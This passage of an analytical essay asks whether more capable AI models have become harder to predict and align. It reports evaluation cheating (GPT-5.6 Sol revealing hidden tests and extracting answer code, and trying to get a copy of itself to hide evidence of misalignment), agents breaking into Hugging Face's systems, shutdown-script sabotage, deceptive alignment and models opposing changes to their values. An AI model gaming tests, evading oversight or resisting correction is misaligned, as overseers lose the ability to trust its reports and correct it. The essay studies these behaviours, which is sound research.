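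Comparisons between successive generations were just as mixed. The misconduct rate rose in four of nine product families and fell in five. Only two of these changes were clearly larger than sampling error. The rate rose from 40.0 to 62.8 per cent between Grok 4.1 and 4.20, and from 6.3 to 21.2 per cent between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.5. Newer models are usually more capable, but their developers have also changed their training methods, so greater capability may explain little of these two increases.

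Even the comparisons by size are less well controlled than those in the 2022 experiments. Li and colleagues assume that the models in each family were trained the same way, which outsiders cannot check for a proprietary model like Max-Preview. The scenarios are artificial, and no human verified the grades. Misconduct can also depend heavily on the setting. It occurred in 66.7 per cent of runs when agents analysed experimental data for a journal submission, but in 4.5 per cent when they did a very similar task for a grant renewal. That gap is much larger than either difference between smaller and larger models.

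### When cheating spoils the measurement

The research organisation METR (2026) encountered a related problem when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR measures a model's *50% time horizon*, the length of task that the model has a 50% chance of completing, where length is how long the task would take a skilled person. Sol often cheated on the tasks, which are mostly about software, for example by using its intermediate submissions to reveal hidden tests or by extracting source code that contained the expected answer.

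METR normally counts attempts that involve cheating as failures, which gave Sol a time horizon of about 11.3 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. Excluding them gave 71 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement of what Sol can do.

Sol had the highest detected cheating rate METR had found for any public model in its standard test set-up, but not the longest time horizon. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that Sol's time horizon of 11.3 hours is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6's and behind Claude Mythos's. So cheating did not simply rise with measured capability. However, the comparison is hard to interpret because counting cheating as failure lowers the score of a model that could perhaps have solved some of those tasks without cheating.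 METR also believes that the wording of prompts and task instructions affects how often models cheat.

For the argument about alignment, this result is more useful as a warning about measurement than as a data point on a trend. Plotting reward hacking against capability requires measuring the two separately, which researchers could not do with Sol. METR's report also warrants some caution because OpenAI reviewed and approved it before publication. METR understood the review to cover only confidential information and says the review did not change its conclusions, but it acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked some of them.

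### Better aligned, and riskier

A model can be better aligned than earlier ones and still pose a greater risk from misalignment, as Anthropic's assessments of Claude Mythos Preview illustrate. *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published in April, calls Mythos Preview the best-aligned model the company had released. It also rates the overall risk from misalignment as "very low, but higher than for previous models". In the system card, the report that accompanies the model's release, Anthropic judges that Mythos Preview probably poses the greatest alignment-related risk of any model it had released, in a passage reproduced in *excerpts and notes on mythos model card*.

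The card compares the model to a mountain guide, in an analogy quoted in the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. A careful, experienced guide can put clients in more danger than a careless novice, for example by leading them up harder mountains.

Anthropic's method separately estimates how likely a model is to attempt something harmful and how likely the attempt is to succeed despite monitoring and security. Suppose an older model does 10,000 tasks a month, takes a harmful shortcut in one task out of 1,000, and gets past the safeguards in one attempt out of ten. It makes ten attempts a month, and one succeeds. A newer model takes such shortcuts in only one task out of 5,000, but it does 100,000 tasks a month and gets past the safeguards in one attempt out of five. It makes 20 attempts a month, and four succeed.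 The newer model does more harm even though it is five times better by the usual measure of behaviour, the rate of harmful attempts per task.

Only part of that increase would be due to capability itself. Mythos Preview is much better at programming and computer security than earlier models, which Anthropic says makes it better at working around restrictions. But Anthropic also chose to use it more autonomously, and could remove some of the additional risk by restricting that use.

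Greater capability can also weaken the evidence that a model is safe. Anthropic relies partly on experience with earlier models, which showed no sign of pursuing dangerous goals of their own. It gave this evidence less weight for Mythos Preview because the jump in capability from Claude Opus 4.6 was larger than the jumps between previous releases. This is a modest example of safety becoming harder to establish while measured alignment improves.

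Later assessments do not show steady improvement. In June 2026, Anthropic described Claude Mythos 5's behaviour as slightly less aligned than Mythos Preview's, but better than that of most earlier Claude models. It said that Mythos 5 still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions. In the September card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". It attributed the change to its own greater uncertainty after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations, so the higher rating does not mean that the models had acquired worse goals.

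In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. In September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its permissions in internal tests. The decision suggests that a company can find a model useful enough to prepare for release and still not trust it. But neither event shows whether the main cause was capability, training or the agents' access.

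Training is an especially plausible alternative explanation. If a model learns during reinforcement learning to pass tests by writing the expected answers into its code instead of solving the problem, it may do the same for customers. Anthropic checks its training tasks for flaws that allow this and fixed many before training Mythos Preview, but it missed some. A later model could cheat less because its developers had found more of the flaws, or cheat more because they had trained it longer on tasks that still had them. Either change could coincide with an increase in capability but have little to do with it.

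To isolate the effect of capability, developers would have to train models of several sizes with the same tasks, reward and amount of reinforcement learning, then test them with the same tools and permissions. The gpt-oss comparison may come closest to this among recent models, but its ten regressions against four improvements are weak evidence.

Even a perfectly controlled comparison would count only the misconduct that researchers detect. METR found Sol's open cheating mildly reassuring because it suggested that OpenAI would probably notice more dangerous tendencies too. METR might worry more about a future model that showed far fewer faults, because the model could have learned to hide them. OpenAI had already told METR that Sol had tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. According to METR, distinguishing a well-behaved model from one that is good at evading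 detection would require deep access to a developer's internal systems, which the usual pre-release tests do not provide.

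## Does a better world model make an agent's goal harder to predict?

If good behaviour in tests can be a sign of concealment, it would help to predict what goal training will give an agent. *Unpredictability and the Increasing Difficulty of AI Alignment for Increasingly Intelligent AI* gives a "central reason" to expect this prediction to get harder as agents become more intelligent. It argues that an agent's value function depends on its world model, which gets harder for people to capture as it improves. It concludes that exact prediction is impossible if the agent is intelligent enough.

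This reasoning is plausible for value functions, but a little algebra shows why it does not carry over so easily to goals.

### Value changes, reward does not

For an agent that follows a fixed policy, the values of all states satisfy v = r + γPv. Here v lists the value of each state, r lists the rewards, and P is a table of the probabilities of moving from any state to any other in one step under that policy. Solving for v gives

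v = (I − γP)⁻¹ r

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves any list unchanged. The inverse equals I + γP + γ²P² + …, and its entries count how often the agent can expect to visit each state, with later visits counting for less. Value is therefore expected visits multiplied by rewards. A better world model gives the agent a more accurate estimate of P. It usually also leads the agent to a better policy, which changes P itself. Neither change affects r.

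Suppose a delivery robot gets a reward of 10 for reaching a depot and loses 1 for every step, without discounting. It knows an 8-step route, so its starting point has a value of 10 − 8 = 2. Then it learns of a 3-step shortcut, and the value rises to 10 − 3 = 7. An observer who hasn't heard of the shortcut will be wrong about the value function, but will still be right about the goal and correctly expect the robot to end up at the depot.

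Some agents keep their world model separate from their goal. In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) describe PlaNet, which plans with a learned transition model that predicts the next state and a separate learned reward model that scores it. They point out that if an agent's reward model is systematically biased, improving its transition model could make matters worse, because the agent would plan more competently towards the wrong goal. That is a good reason to want to know the goal precisely, but it doesn't make the goal harder to know.

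The post also mentions that developers now train models in several consecutive stages, which may make the resulting value function harder to predict. This seems right, but developers could in principle train an equally capable model in a simpler way.

### When the critic acts as the goal

The separation is less clear in a network that has no reward model to inspect. Developers use the reward function during training, but the finished network need not contain it. *What Values May an AI Learn?*, a post in an introductory series on alignment, therefore looks for the goal in the *critic*, the part of some agents that learns to estimate value. Its example is a chatbot with an actor that proposes texts, a model that predicts the user's reply, and a critic that scores each proposal based on the model's internal states. The chatbot sends a text only if the score is high, so its goal is in effect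 whatever the critic scores highly. Max_He-Ho's phrase "goal/value function" is fair for an agent like this.

An observer may also need to know the agent's world model to infer its rewards from its critic. Rearranging the equation above gives r = v − γPv, so the reward for a step is the value of the current state minus the discounted value of the next one. Suppose an observer can read the values in the delivery robot's critic but thinks the robot still takes the long route. The start is worth 7, and the first square of the long route is worth 6, because from there the robot would turn back and take the shortcut. The observer concludes that the robot earns 7 − 6 = 1 for its first step. Someone who knows about the shortcut would use the value of its first square, which is 8, and correctly calculate that the robot loses 1. This example is probably the strongest support for the post's central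 reason, because a mistake about the robot's world model leads to a mistake about its goal.

But a critic does not always show what an agent pursues. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a video game where the agent must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end.

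They then found that the critic's estimates for 950 images from the game were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and that the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. The agent's behavior did not match the goal these estimates suggested, which was to reach the wall. When the researchers made the wall permeable, the agent ran straight through it in all 114 cases where it got that far, although the critic gave the highest value to the spot just before it. Apparently the actor had learned to move right, the critic had learned to value the wall, and neither had learned to value the coin.

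These agents used the critic only to guide their training. An agent that consults its critic whenever it chooses a plan would presumably follow the critic more closely. *What Values May an AI Learn?* concedes that current language models have no separate actor, model and critic. It says a separate critic would be an advantage for alignment, because people would at least know where to look for the goal.

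### Goals in the agent's own concepts

A better model can also change the concepts an agent uses to represent its goal. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) studied agents whose goals refer to things in their own model of the world, or *ontology*. If such an agent replaces its model, its goal may no longer have a clear meaning, which de Blanc calls an *ontological crisis*. In one example, an agent that knows only classical physics aims to keep a region at a certain temperature, which it understands in terms of how atoms move. When it adopts quantum physics, its new model may not contain atoms as clearly defined objects, so it has to work out what its goal now refers to.

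De Blanc suggests translating the goal from the old model to the new one. His method matches the states of the two models so that each can simulate the other as closely as possible and both predict the same observations. He tried it on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right-hand end. The agent then discovers a fifth position. The method matched the new right-hand end to the old one, so the agent's goal was still to stand at the right-hand end.

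That goal was easy to translate because the agent can see when it is at an end of the corridor, but a goal of standing somewhere in the middle is harder. In de Blanc's solution, the fourth position in the new model corresponds to the third in the old one, and the new middle position corresponds about equally to the old second and third. An agent that wanted to stand in the third position would now move to the fourth, and would consider the middle position about half as good. If its designers had meant "third from the left", they would have got "second from the right". Someone who knew the original goal exactly could not have predicted this without also knowing how the agent translates goals.

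De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says it takes too much computation for large models. A neural network that learns its own concepts may have no explicit translation rule to study. *What Values May an AI Learn?* gives the example of an AI that values being helpful to its operators. Helpfulness is mainly a property of actions, so it is unclear what such an AI would want if it became superintelligent and started ranking whole futures of the universe.

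The alignment researcher John Wentworth has written about a related difficulty, the *pointers problem*. People care about things in their own model of the world, such as trees or the happiness of their friends. An AI can pursue these things only if something in its own model corresponds to them. According to the *natural abstraction hypothesis*, there often will be something that corresponds, because many kinds of mind arrive at roughly the same high-level concepts. If this is true, a better world model might make an AI's concepts more familiar to people.

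A commenter on *What Values May an AI Learn?* objected that the hypothesis applies mainly to the world model, which training fits to a rich environment. Training fits the critic to a reward, which is a single number and leaves much less room for learning rich concepts. Another commenter replied that this number can carry a lot of information over the course of training if a capable judge awards it.

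Ontological crises are a better reason than the Bellman equation to think that improving an agent's world model can make its goal less predictable. But they arise only when the agent's concepts change. A robot that finds a shortcut through a familiar yard improves its model without changing its concepts.

### Inferring a goal from behaviour

If people cannot read an agent's goal from its internals, they can try to infer it from the agent's behaviour. *Inverse reinforcement learning* does this by working out what rewards would explain the behaviour. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) describes the set of all reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. There is always more than one, because a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, and doubling all the rewards doesn't change which policy is best. These cases are harmless, but others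 are not. For example, a robot that heads straight for a depot might have the goal of reaching the depot or of reaching the charging point inside.

If the agent always acts optimally, observers can in principle remove the ambiguity that matters by watching it in enough different environments. For example, a robot that wants electricity will follow the charging point when someone moves it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that such observation is not enough when nobody knows how rational the agent is. They split a policy π into a reward function R and a *planner* p, which turns rewards into behaviour, so that p(R) = π. For any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The robot would behave the same way if it wanted to reach the depot and planned well,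 if it wanted to avoid the depot and always chose the worst possible plan, or if it wanted nothing and just behaved that way.

Armstrong and Mindermann found that preferring simple explanations doesn't rule out the strange ones. Reversing both the reward and the planner hardly changes an explanation's complexity. The explanation that the agent wants nothing is among the simplest, and is probably simpler than a realistic account of a person's goals and biases. They conclude that observers have to make assumptions about what counts as roughly rational behaviour, because they cannot learn this from observation alone.

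Armstrong and Mindermann wrote about machines that try to learn what people want, but their result applies equally to people who try to learn a machine's goals. It suggests that competence can make goals easier to infer. A clumsy robot that passes the depot might have another goal or might be lost, but a very competent one was probably not trying to stop there.

To benefit from this, observers need good reason to think the agent is competent, and they need to know roughly what it knows. Someone who doesn't know about the shortcut might see the robot turn into an alley and conclude that it wants something there. A better world model therefore makes the agent's goal easier to infer because the agent makes fewer mistakes that could obscure it, but also harder to infer because the agent acts more often on facts that the observer lacks. Which effect is larger probably depends on how far the agent's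 knowledge exceeds the observer's.

### Many goals fit the same training

Developers face a similar ambiguity before they release a system, because many goals can earn full reward in the situations they train it on. *Goal misgeneralisation* occurs when an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue something other than the intended goal. It is a form of inner misalignment, and the CoinRun agent is the standard example. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that it can also occur when the reward itself is flawed.

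An agent can get a decent score even if it isn't pursuing the intended goal. In a follow-up experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of levels with the coin in a new place. A baseline agent got it in 55.5 per cent, and the small difference could be due to the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava rather than an attempt to get coins. When the trained agent missed the coin, it kept moving right.

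We also can't work out from the reward alone which goal an agent will learn. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time. The reward didn't favour colour over shape, so the preference must have come from the way the network learns.

In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues found similar failures in other kinds of system. One agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, and trained alongside an expert bot that knew the order. The researchers then replaced the expert with a bot that always chose a wrong order. The agent followed this bot and did much worse than it would have by acting at random, even though it could observe that its rewards were negative. The researchers also showed Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters,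 ten examples of arithmetic with two unknown variables, in which the computer first asks for the missing values. When they gave it "6 + 2", it asked what 6 was.

More varied training often helps. Langosco and colleagues greatly improved the CoinRun agent's behaviour by placing the coin at random in 2 per cent of the training levels. But developers have to know which features to vary, and some features stay the same throughout training without anyone noticing. A scheduling assistant trained before 2020, for instance, could have seen years of social appointments without encountering a pandemic.

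The connection with capability is less direct than the post's central reason suggests. An agent needs some capability to pursue a goal in a new situation, because otherwise it just breaks down. Greater capability can also create the new situation. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to chop down trees that grow back more slowly when fewer are left. While the agent was still clumsy, "chop sustainably" and "chop as fast as possible" both required it to get better at chopping. As soon as it became good at chopping, it usually cut down every tree, and it got almost no reward for a long time before it learned to leave some standing.

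This supports the idea that people may learn too little about an agent's goal from watching a weaker version of it, but it does not show that larger models misgeneralise more often. Shah and colleagues list the effect of scale as an open question and note that larger models and more data often make systems more robust to new situations.

### Can finite tests settle what a model has learned?

The philosopher Marcus Arvan thinks no amount of testing can solve this problem. In Scientific American's *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*, he compares two rules a language model might have learned. The first is to tell people the truth, and the second is to tell people the truth until it gains power over humanity at midnight on 1 January 2026, and then to lie in pursuit of its own goals. Both rules fit everything anyone could have observed before that date. Since there are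 infinitely many such rules, and any evidence covers only a tiny part of the situations a model could face, Arvan concludes that researchers can never know whether a model is aligned until it misbehaves. He calls alignment "a fool's errand" and applies his argument to studying a model's internals as well as testing its behaviour.

If this reasoning were enough, it would rule out nearly all knowledge about the future. Every observation of a bridge fits both the theory that it will keep standing and the theory that it will collapse next Tuesday. The philosopher Nelson Goodman made the same point about emeralds. All the emeralds people have seen are green, but they are also "grue", a word he invented for things that are green if examined before some future date and otherwise blue. People still expect the next emerald to be green, and engineers trust bridges, because they have reasons to consider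 some theories far more likely than others. Arvan's own alternative also depends on such judgements. He proposes relying on police, armies and social incentives, as people do with each other, but nobody could expect these to work without generalising from past cases.

Arvan's argument applies to systems of any capability. A spam filter, for example, might have learned to block spam only until a certain date. The argument therefore gives no reason to think that goals become harder to predict as systems improve.

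His example is more worrying if the agent's behaviour changes when it gains power rather than on an arbitrary date, because an agent with the wrong goal could have a reason to behave well until it no longer needed to. As Arvan notes, no safety test has given a language model real power over humanity, so developers have to extrapolate from simulations. A bridge engineer would be in a similar position if the bridge had to carry lorries far heavier than any used in testing.

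### When the agent knows about the test

Shah and colleagues describe two hypothetical systems, both very knowledgeable. One does its task as intended. The other has a different goal but behaves well for as long as it has to, because it knows that its developers may shut it down if it behaves badly. This second case is called *deceptive alignment*. The two systems act identically throughout training, so the developers cannot tell from behaviour which one they have.

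A deceptive system needs a good world model. It has to understand that it is an AI system in training, what its overseers are looking for, and when they are watching. Ngo and colleagues call this kind of knowledge *situational awareness*. They report that an early version of GPT-4 correctly answered 85 per cent of a set of questions on topics such as its own architecture and training. Knowing such facts falls far short of using them to deceive anyone, but Ngo and colleagues also describe a simple precursor of deception. Digital organisms in a simulation evolved to recognise when the researchers were evaluating them and to stop the unwanted behaviour until the evaluation was over.

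Developers learn less from a test if a misaligned system can recognise it. Suppose one system in ten has the wrong goal. An aligned system always passes the test, while a misaligned one that does not recognise it passes 20 per cent of the time. After a pass, the chance that the system is misaligned falls from 10 per cent to about 2 per cent. If a misaligned system recognises the test and always passes, the chance stays at 10 per cent.

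Here a better world model does make the goal harder to infer, and it can undo the advantage that competence gives to observers. A competent agent that wants to avoid being shut down will behave well wherever it expects someone to be watching, so observing it in more environments of that kind will not help to infer its goal. Ngo and colleagues add that punishing bad behaviour may make the problem worse, because it can teach a system which kinds of misconduct go unnoticed.

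The effect depends on the agent already having a goal worth hiding, so it does not make misalignment more likely. Deception may also be detectable. Shah and colleagues argue that a system that misleads its developers must in some sense "know" that they would object, and that researchers might find this knowledge in its internals. They admit that the system might also learn to deceive the tools used to read those internals. Audits for hidden goals are meant to find such a system before it acts.

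### Knowing what people want

People are part of the world, so a better world model should also contain a better model of what they want. Matthew Barnett made an argument of this kind in 2023, when language models had become fairly good at judging what people would find acceptable. If an AI already represents human wishes accurately, developers no longer have to write those wishes down and only have to get the AI to act on what it knows. *What Values May an AI Learn?* likewise describes directing an AI to its own model of human judgement as simpler than specifying everything people care about, although the AI would have to distinguish the values people endorse on reflection from passing urges, and developers would have to prevent it from manipulating people.

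The usual reply is that knowing what people want is different from wanting it. Shah and colleagues imagine an assistant that learned to arrange Alice's social life before the pandemic, when she always met her friends in restaurants, and so acquired the goal of booking restaurants. When the pandemic comes, it knows that Alice would prefer a video call, but it still tries to book a table. It uses its knowledge of Alice to persuade her more effectively, falsely telling her that vaccinated people cannot catch COVID.

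A more detailed version of the reply concerns what training rewards. Suppose human raters reward a chatbot for honesty. *What Values May an AI Learn?* suggests that a critic could learn to favour texts that match the model's beliefs. But a model that predicts how people will respond also represents their beliefs, so the critic could just as easily learn to favour texts that match the rater's beliefs, since the two rules are about equally simple. Training favours the second rule because, whenever a rater is mistaken, telling the rater what they already believe earns more reward than telling the truth.

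This reply shows that knowing what people want is not enough for alignment, but such knowledge could still help. A system cannot learn to pursue what people want if it cannot represent it, and a weaker model may be unable to. A more capable system can represent the intended goal, but also similar goals, such as pleasing the rater. Which of these it learns depends heavily on the quality of the feedback and on its starting point. *What Values May an AI Learn?* argues that current language models are mostly nice in large part because they start out by imitating human reasoning, and that this influence may weaken as developers use more reinforcement learning. One of its suggestions is to instil good values early in training and to stop training the critic before it learns to value the reward itself.

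## Have AI models become harder to predict as they improved?

Researchers can measure a language model's predictability directly by asking it the same question many times and seeing how much its answers vary. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Hot Mess of AI* to find out whether models keep making the same mistake, as an agent with the wrong goal would, or go wrong in a different way each time. Sohl-Dickstein (2023), one of the team, had already argued for the second possibility. He observed that people, apparently the smartest creatures on the planet, are often a "hot mess" of inconsistent and self-undermining behaviour, and suspected that machines would also become less coherent as they became more intelligent.

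### Consistent and inconsistent errors

The study divides a model's error on a question into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance measures how much its answers scatter around that average. *Error-incoherence* is the share of the total error that comes from variance. It is 0 if the model makes the same mistake every time.

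Suppose a question has three options and A is right. A small model picks A 30 per cent of the time, B 60 per cent and C 10 per cent, so its average answer is (0.3, 0.6, 0.1), while the right answer is (1, 0, 0). The squared differences add up to 0.49 + 0.36 + 0.01 = 0.86, which is bias². The variance is 1 − (0.09 + 0.36 + 0.01) = 0.54. Error-incoherence is then 0.54 out of 1.40, or 39 per cent. (The study's main results use a version of this calculation based on KL divergence, but the team got similar results with squared differences.)

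Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 models, which have up to 32 billion parameters. The tasks included general knowledge questions from the MMLU test, harder science questions from GPQA, real programming problems, and questions about safety, such as how the model would respond to being disconnected. The researchers generally collected at least 30 answers to each question.

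The clearest result is that, on every task, the frontier models' errors became less consistent as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. This is partly because harder questions need more reasoning, but the pattern also held within single questions. The longer half of the answers to each question was about as accurate as the shorter half, but its errors were much less consistent. However, giving models a larger budget for reasoning made errors slightly more consistent in every model except Sonnet 4. Long reasoning may therefore be partly a symptom of the inconsistency, because models tend to continue for longer once their reasoning has gone wrong.

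The results for model size are weaker. As the Qwen3 models got larger, their errors became more consistent on easy MMLU questions and less consistent on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. Bias fell at a similar rate on all questions, but variance fell much more slowly on the hard ones, so variance made up more of the remaining error there.

Hägele and colleagues found a clearer trend in an artificial task. They trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. The larger of these networks got closer to that point, but a larger share of their remaining error was variance. The researchers suggest that the networks learned what to aim for sooner than they learned to pursue it steadily.

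### What haphazard failures would mean for the argument

At face value, these results support one part of Max_He-Ho's argument and weaken another. Companies give more capable models longer tasks, so if failures on longer tasks are less consistent, the models' actions will become harder to predict, as the post claims. But the post also expects harm from agents that pursue a slightly wrong goal more and more effectively. If most failures are haphazard, this kind of pursuit causes a smaller share of them. Hägele and colleagues expect failures to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

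This unpredictability also differs from the kind in the post, where people cannot foresee what an agent will do because it knows things they don't. Here the same model does different things on different runs even though its knowledge has not changed, so a better world model does not explain the difference. This variation is more like the unpredictability of RandomBlue, the imaginary chess player that picks its moves at random, than that of Deep Blue.

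In some ways, random failures are easier to manage than a hidden goal. Developers can estimate how often they happen by repeating a test, and can reduce them by combining several attempts. When Hägele and colleagues averaged o4-mini's answers to GPQA questions, variance was inversely proportional to the number of answers, while bias stayed the same. But averaging is often impractical for an agent acting in the world, because someone would have to undo each attempt before the next.

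The study's tasks had clear right answers, so what the designers wanted differed little from what they measured. Its results therefore give no reason to worry less about flawed objectives. If training rewards the wrong thing, a more capable model may become better and more consistent at achieving it. Hägele and colleagues worry that this kind of bias would come to dominate, and conclude that research on reward hacking and badly specified goals becomes relatively more important.

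### Does varying behaviour mean there is no goal?

The LessWrong post *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* objects that the results for size are mixed and more often show error-incoherence falling as models get larger. In one set of results for Google's Gemma 3 models, it fell in four of five groups of questions and rose only slightly in the hardest group. The post also argues that errors from lack of ability, like those of the small networks in the artificial task, are no evidence of what a system is inclined to do.

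Its main objection is that error-incoherence is a share, so it can rise even as a model becomes more consistent overall. The table compares the small model from the earlier example with two other invented models. The larger model picks A 80 per cent of the time and B 20 per cent. The saboteur does its job 95 per cent of the time and commits the same act of sabotage, for the same reason, the other 5 per cent.

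| | Small model | Larger model | Saboteur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 30% | 80% | 95% |
| Bias² | 0.86 | 0.08 | 0.005 |
| Variance | 0.54 | 0.32 | 0.095 |
| Error-incoherence | 39% | 80% | 95% |

The larger model is easier to predict than the smaller one. It gives its most common answer 80 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for the smaller model. The larger model's error-incoherence is twice as high only because its bias is much lower.

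The saboteur is a more serious problem for the claim about goals. Almost all of its error counts as variance, although all its failures serve the same goal. Under this method, when a question has only two possible answers, a model's error-incoherence on that question equals its accuracy. Hägele and colleagues pool errors over many questions, so their measure does not follow accuracy this closely, and on easy questions it fell as accuracy rose. But high error-incoherence cannot show that a model's failures serve no goal. If the saboteur acted whenever it saw a particular opportunity, a test offering that opportunity would reveal a consistent error, but researchers would have to know which opportunity to offer.

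In a reply in the post's comments, the team accepted some of the criticism. They said that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more precise name for what they had measured, and that some of the writing overstated the implications for alignment.

Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) object more broadly in *An Investigation of Model Coherence* that even a perfectly coherent agent can give varying answers, because a question may be ambiguous or the agent may not care about the answer. They cite experiments in which models sabotaged a shutdown script to finish their work. The sabotage, which looked like self-preservation, largely disappeared once the prompt made clear that allowing the shutdown took priority over the task.

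To rule out both explanations, Graham and colleagues wrote 175 short, clear questions that had either high stakes or an obviously desirable answer. They asked each model every question 20 times, and had another model sort the answers into positions that no single agent could sincerely hold at the same time. OpenAI's and Anthropic's standard models averaged about 1.06 positions per question. This suggests that some of the inconsistency in other studies comes from the questions, but it doesn't prove that these models are coherent, because the method counts only glaring contradictions. Graham and colleagues also report that, on the Hot Mess study's data, most conventional measures of consistency show the opposite trend to error-incoherence.

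Other research is mixed. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) tested six Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and found that larger models answered reworded versions of a question more consistently, as did models that used reasoning. But for agents that carry out tasks, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) reports that smaller models are often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models can solve a problem in more ways. So larger models may have become easier to predict when they answer short questions, but not clearly when they carry out tasks.

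Agents can also fail consistently on hard tasks. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) examined hard questions on which agents behaved in much the same way every time. In 52 of 61 such cases, the agent's answer was marked wrong, though some of these were scoring errors. The models usually got these questions wrong anyway, so the proportion is less striking than it looks.

### Do models have stable preferences?

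A year before the Hot Mess study, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) reported in *Utility Engineering* that larger models have more coherent preferences. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and repeatedly asked 23 language models to choose between two of them. They asked each question in both orders because models sometimes favour whichever option comes first.

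They then looked for a utility function that would explain the choices. In their statistical model, the utility of each outcome x varies around an average μ(x) with variance σ²(x), and the chance of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ converts its argument into a probability using the normal distribution. If x is on average 1 point better than y and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose x about 84 per cent of the time. Mazeika and colleagues estimated the averages and variances from some of a model's choices and checked how well they predicted the others.

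The predictions got better as models became more capable. Larger models were also less likely to have circular preferences, such as preferring x to y, y to z and z to x. For the largest, this happened in fewer than 1 per cent of the sets of three that the researchers sampled. In simple two-step scenarios, larger models' ratings of the early steps fitted a value function more closely, as though they valued those steps for where they led.

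If these utilities are goals, their coherence makes them easier to infer, since people can learn a coherent goal from a sample of choices. But some of the models' preferences were unintended. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and larger models were more opposed to having their values changed. An agent that steadily pursued such preferences would be the kind the post warns about.

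Several later studies question whether the preferences are coherent or amount to goals. One problem is that Mazeika and colleagues required the models to choose. Graham and colleagues point to a similar experiment with a neutral option, which GPT-4o chose in every comparison. The model may have had no preference between the lives of people from different countries, and picked one in the original study only because it had to.

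In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested whether the preferences extend to new cases. For each of 100 of the outcomes, they wrote seven versions, from least to most desirable, and compared every version with 30 other outcomes. A model that prefers x to y should also prefer an improved x to y, so its chance of choosing x should never fall as x gets better. This table shows how often GPT-5.4 models passed that test.

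| | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Mini, the middle size, did better than the largest model in both conditions, and reasoning helped every model. A single small dip across the seven versions counts as a failure, so the low scores may exaggerate how incoherent the models are. This strict rule less easily explains why scores didn't improve steadily with size.

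A model's preferences also depend on what it is doing. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) asked five models to make choices while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The broad ranking of outcomes stayed mostly the same, but the rates at which models traded one outcome for another typically changed by a factor of about 2.5. In a related test that ranked countries, the smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, changed its rankings significantly in 15 of 60 comparisons between contexts, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 33.

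This may be the most direct evidence here that more capable models are harder to predict from a test, though five models are too few to establish a trend. The models' preferences changed systematically between settings, not randomly, so repeating a question in one setting would not reveal what a model prefers in another. Someone who tested the model in enough settings could presumably learn the pattern.

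Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, asked whether models' preferences affect what they do. They first reproduced, in seven models, the finding that a model's choices between outcomes fit a consistent ranking. Then they gave the models writing and translation tasks and told each model that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its work was judged the best. If a model pursued the outcomes it ranked highly, it should have worked harder for them. But judges who did not know which outcome was at stake preferred the work done for a highly ranked outcome only 51.2 per cent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance.

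Telling the models directly how important it was to perform well improved their work, and the result was preferred 76.8 per cent of the time. They also did worse work when success would fund something harmful. So some dispositions from training affect how well a model works, but its ranking of outcomes apparently does not, which is a serious problem for treating the ranking as a goal. Mazeika and colleagues did find that the largest models named their highest-ranked outcome more than 60 per cent of the time when answering open-ended questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire, but these answers are also stated preferences and take no effort to give.

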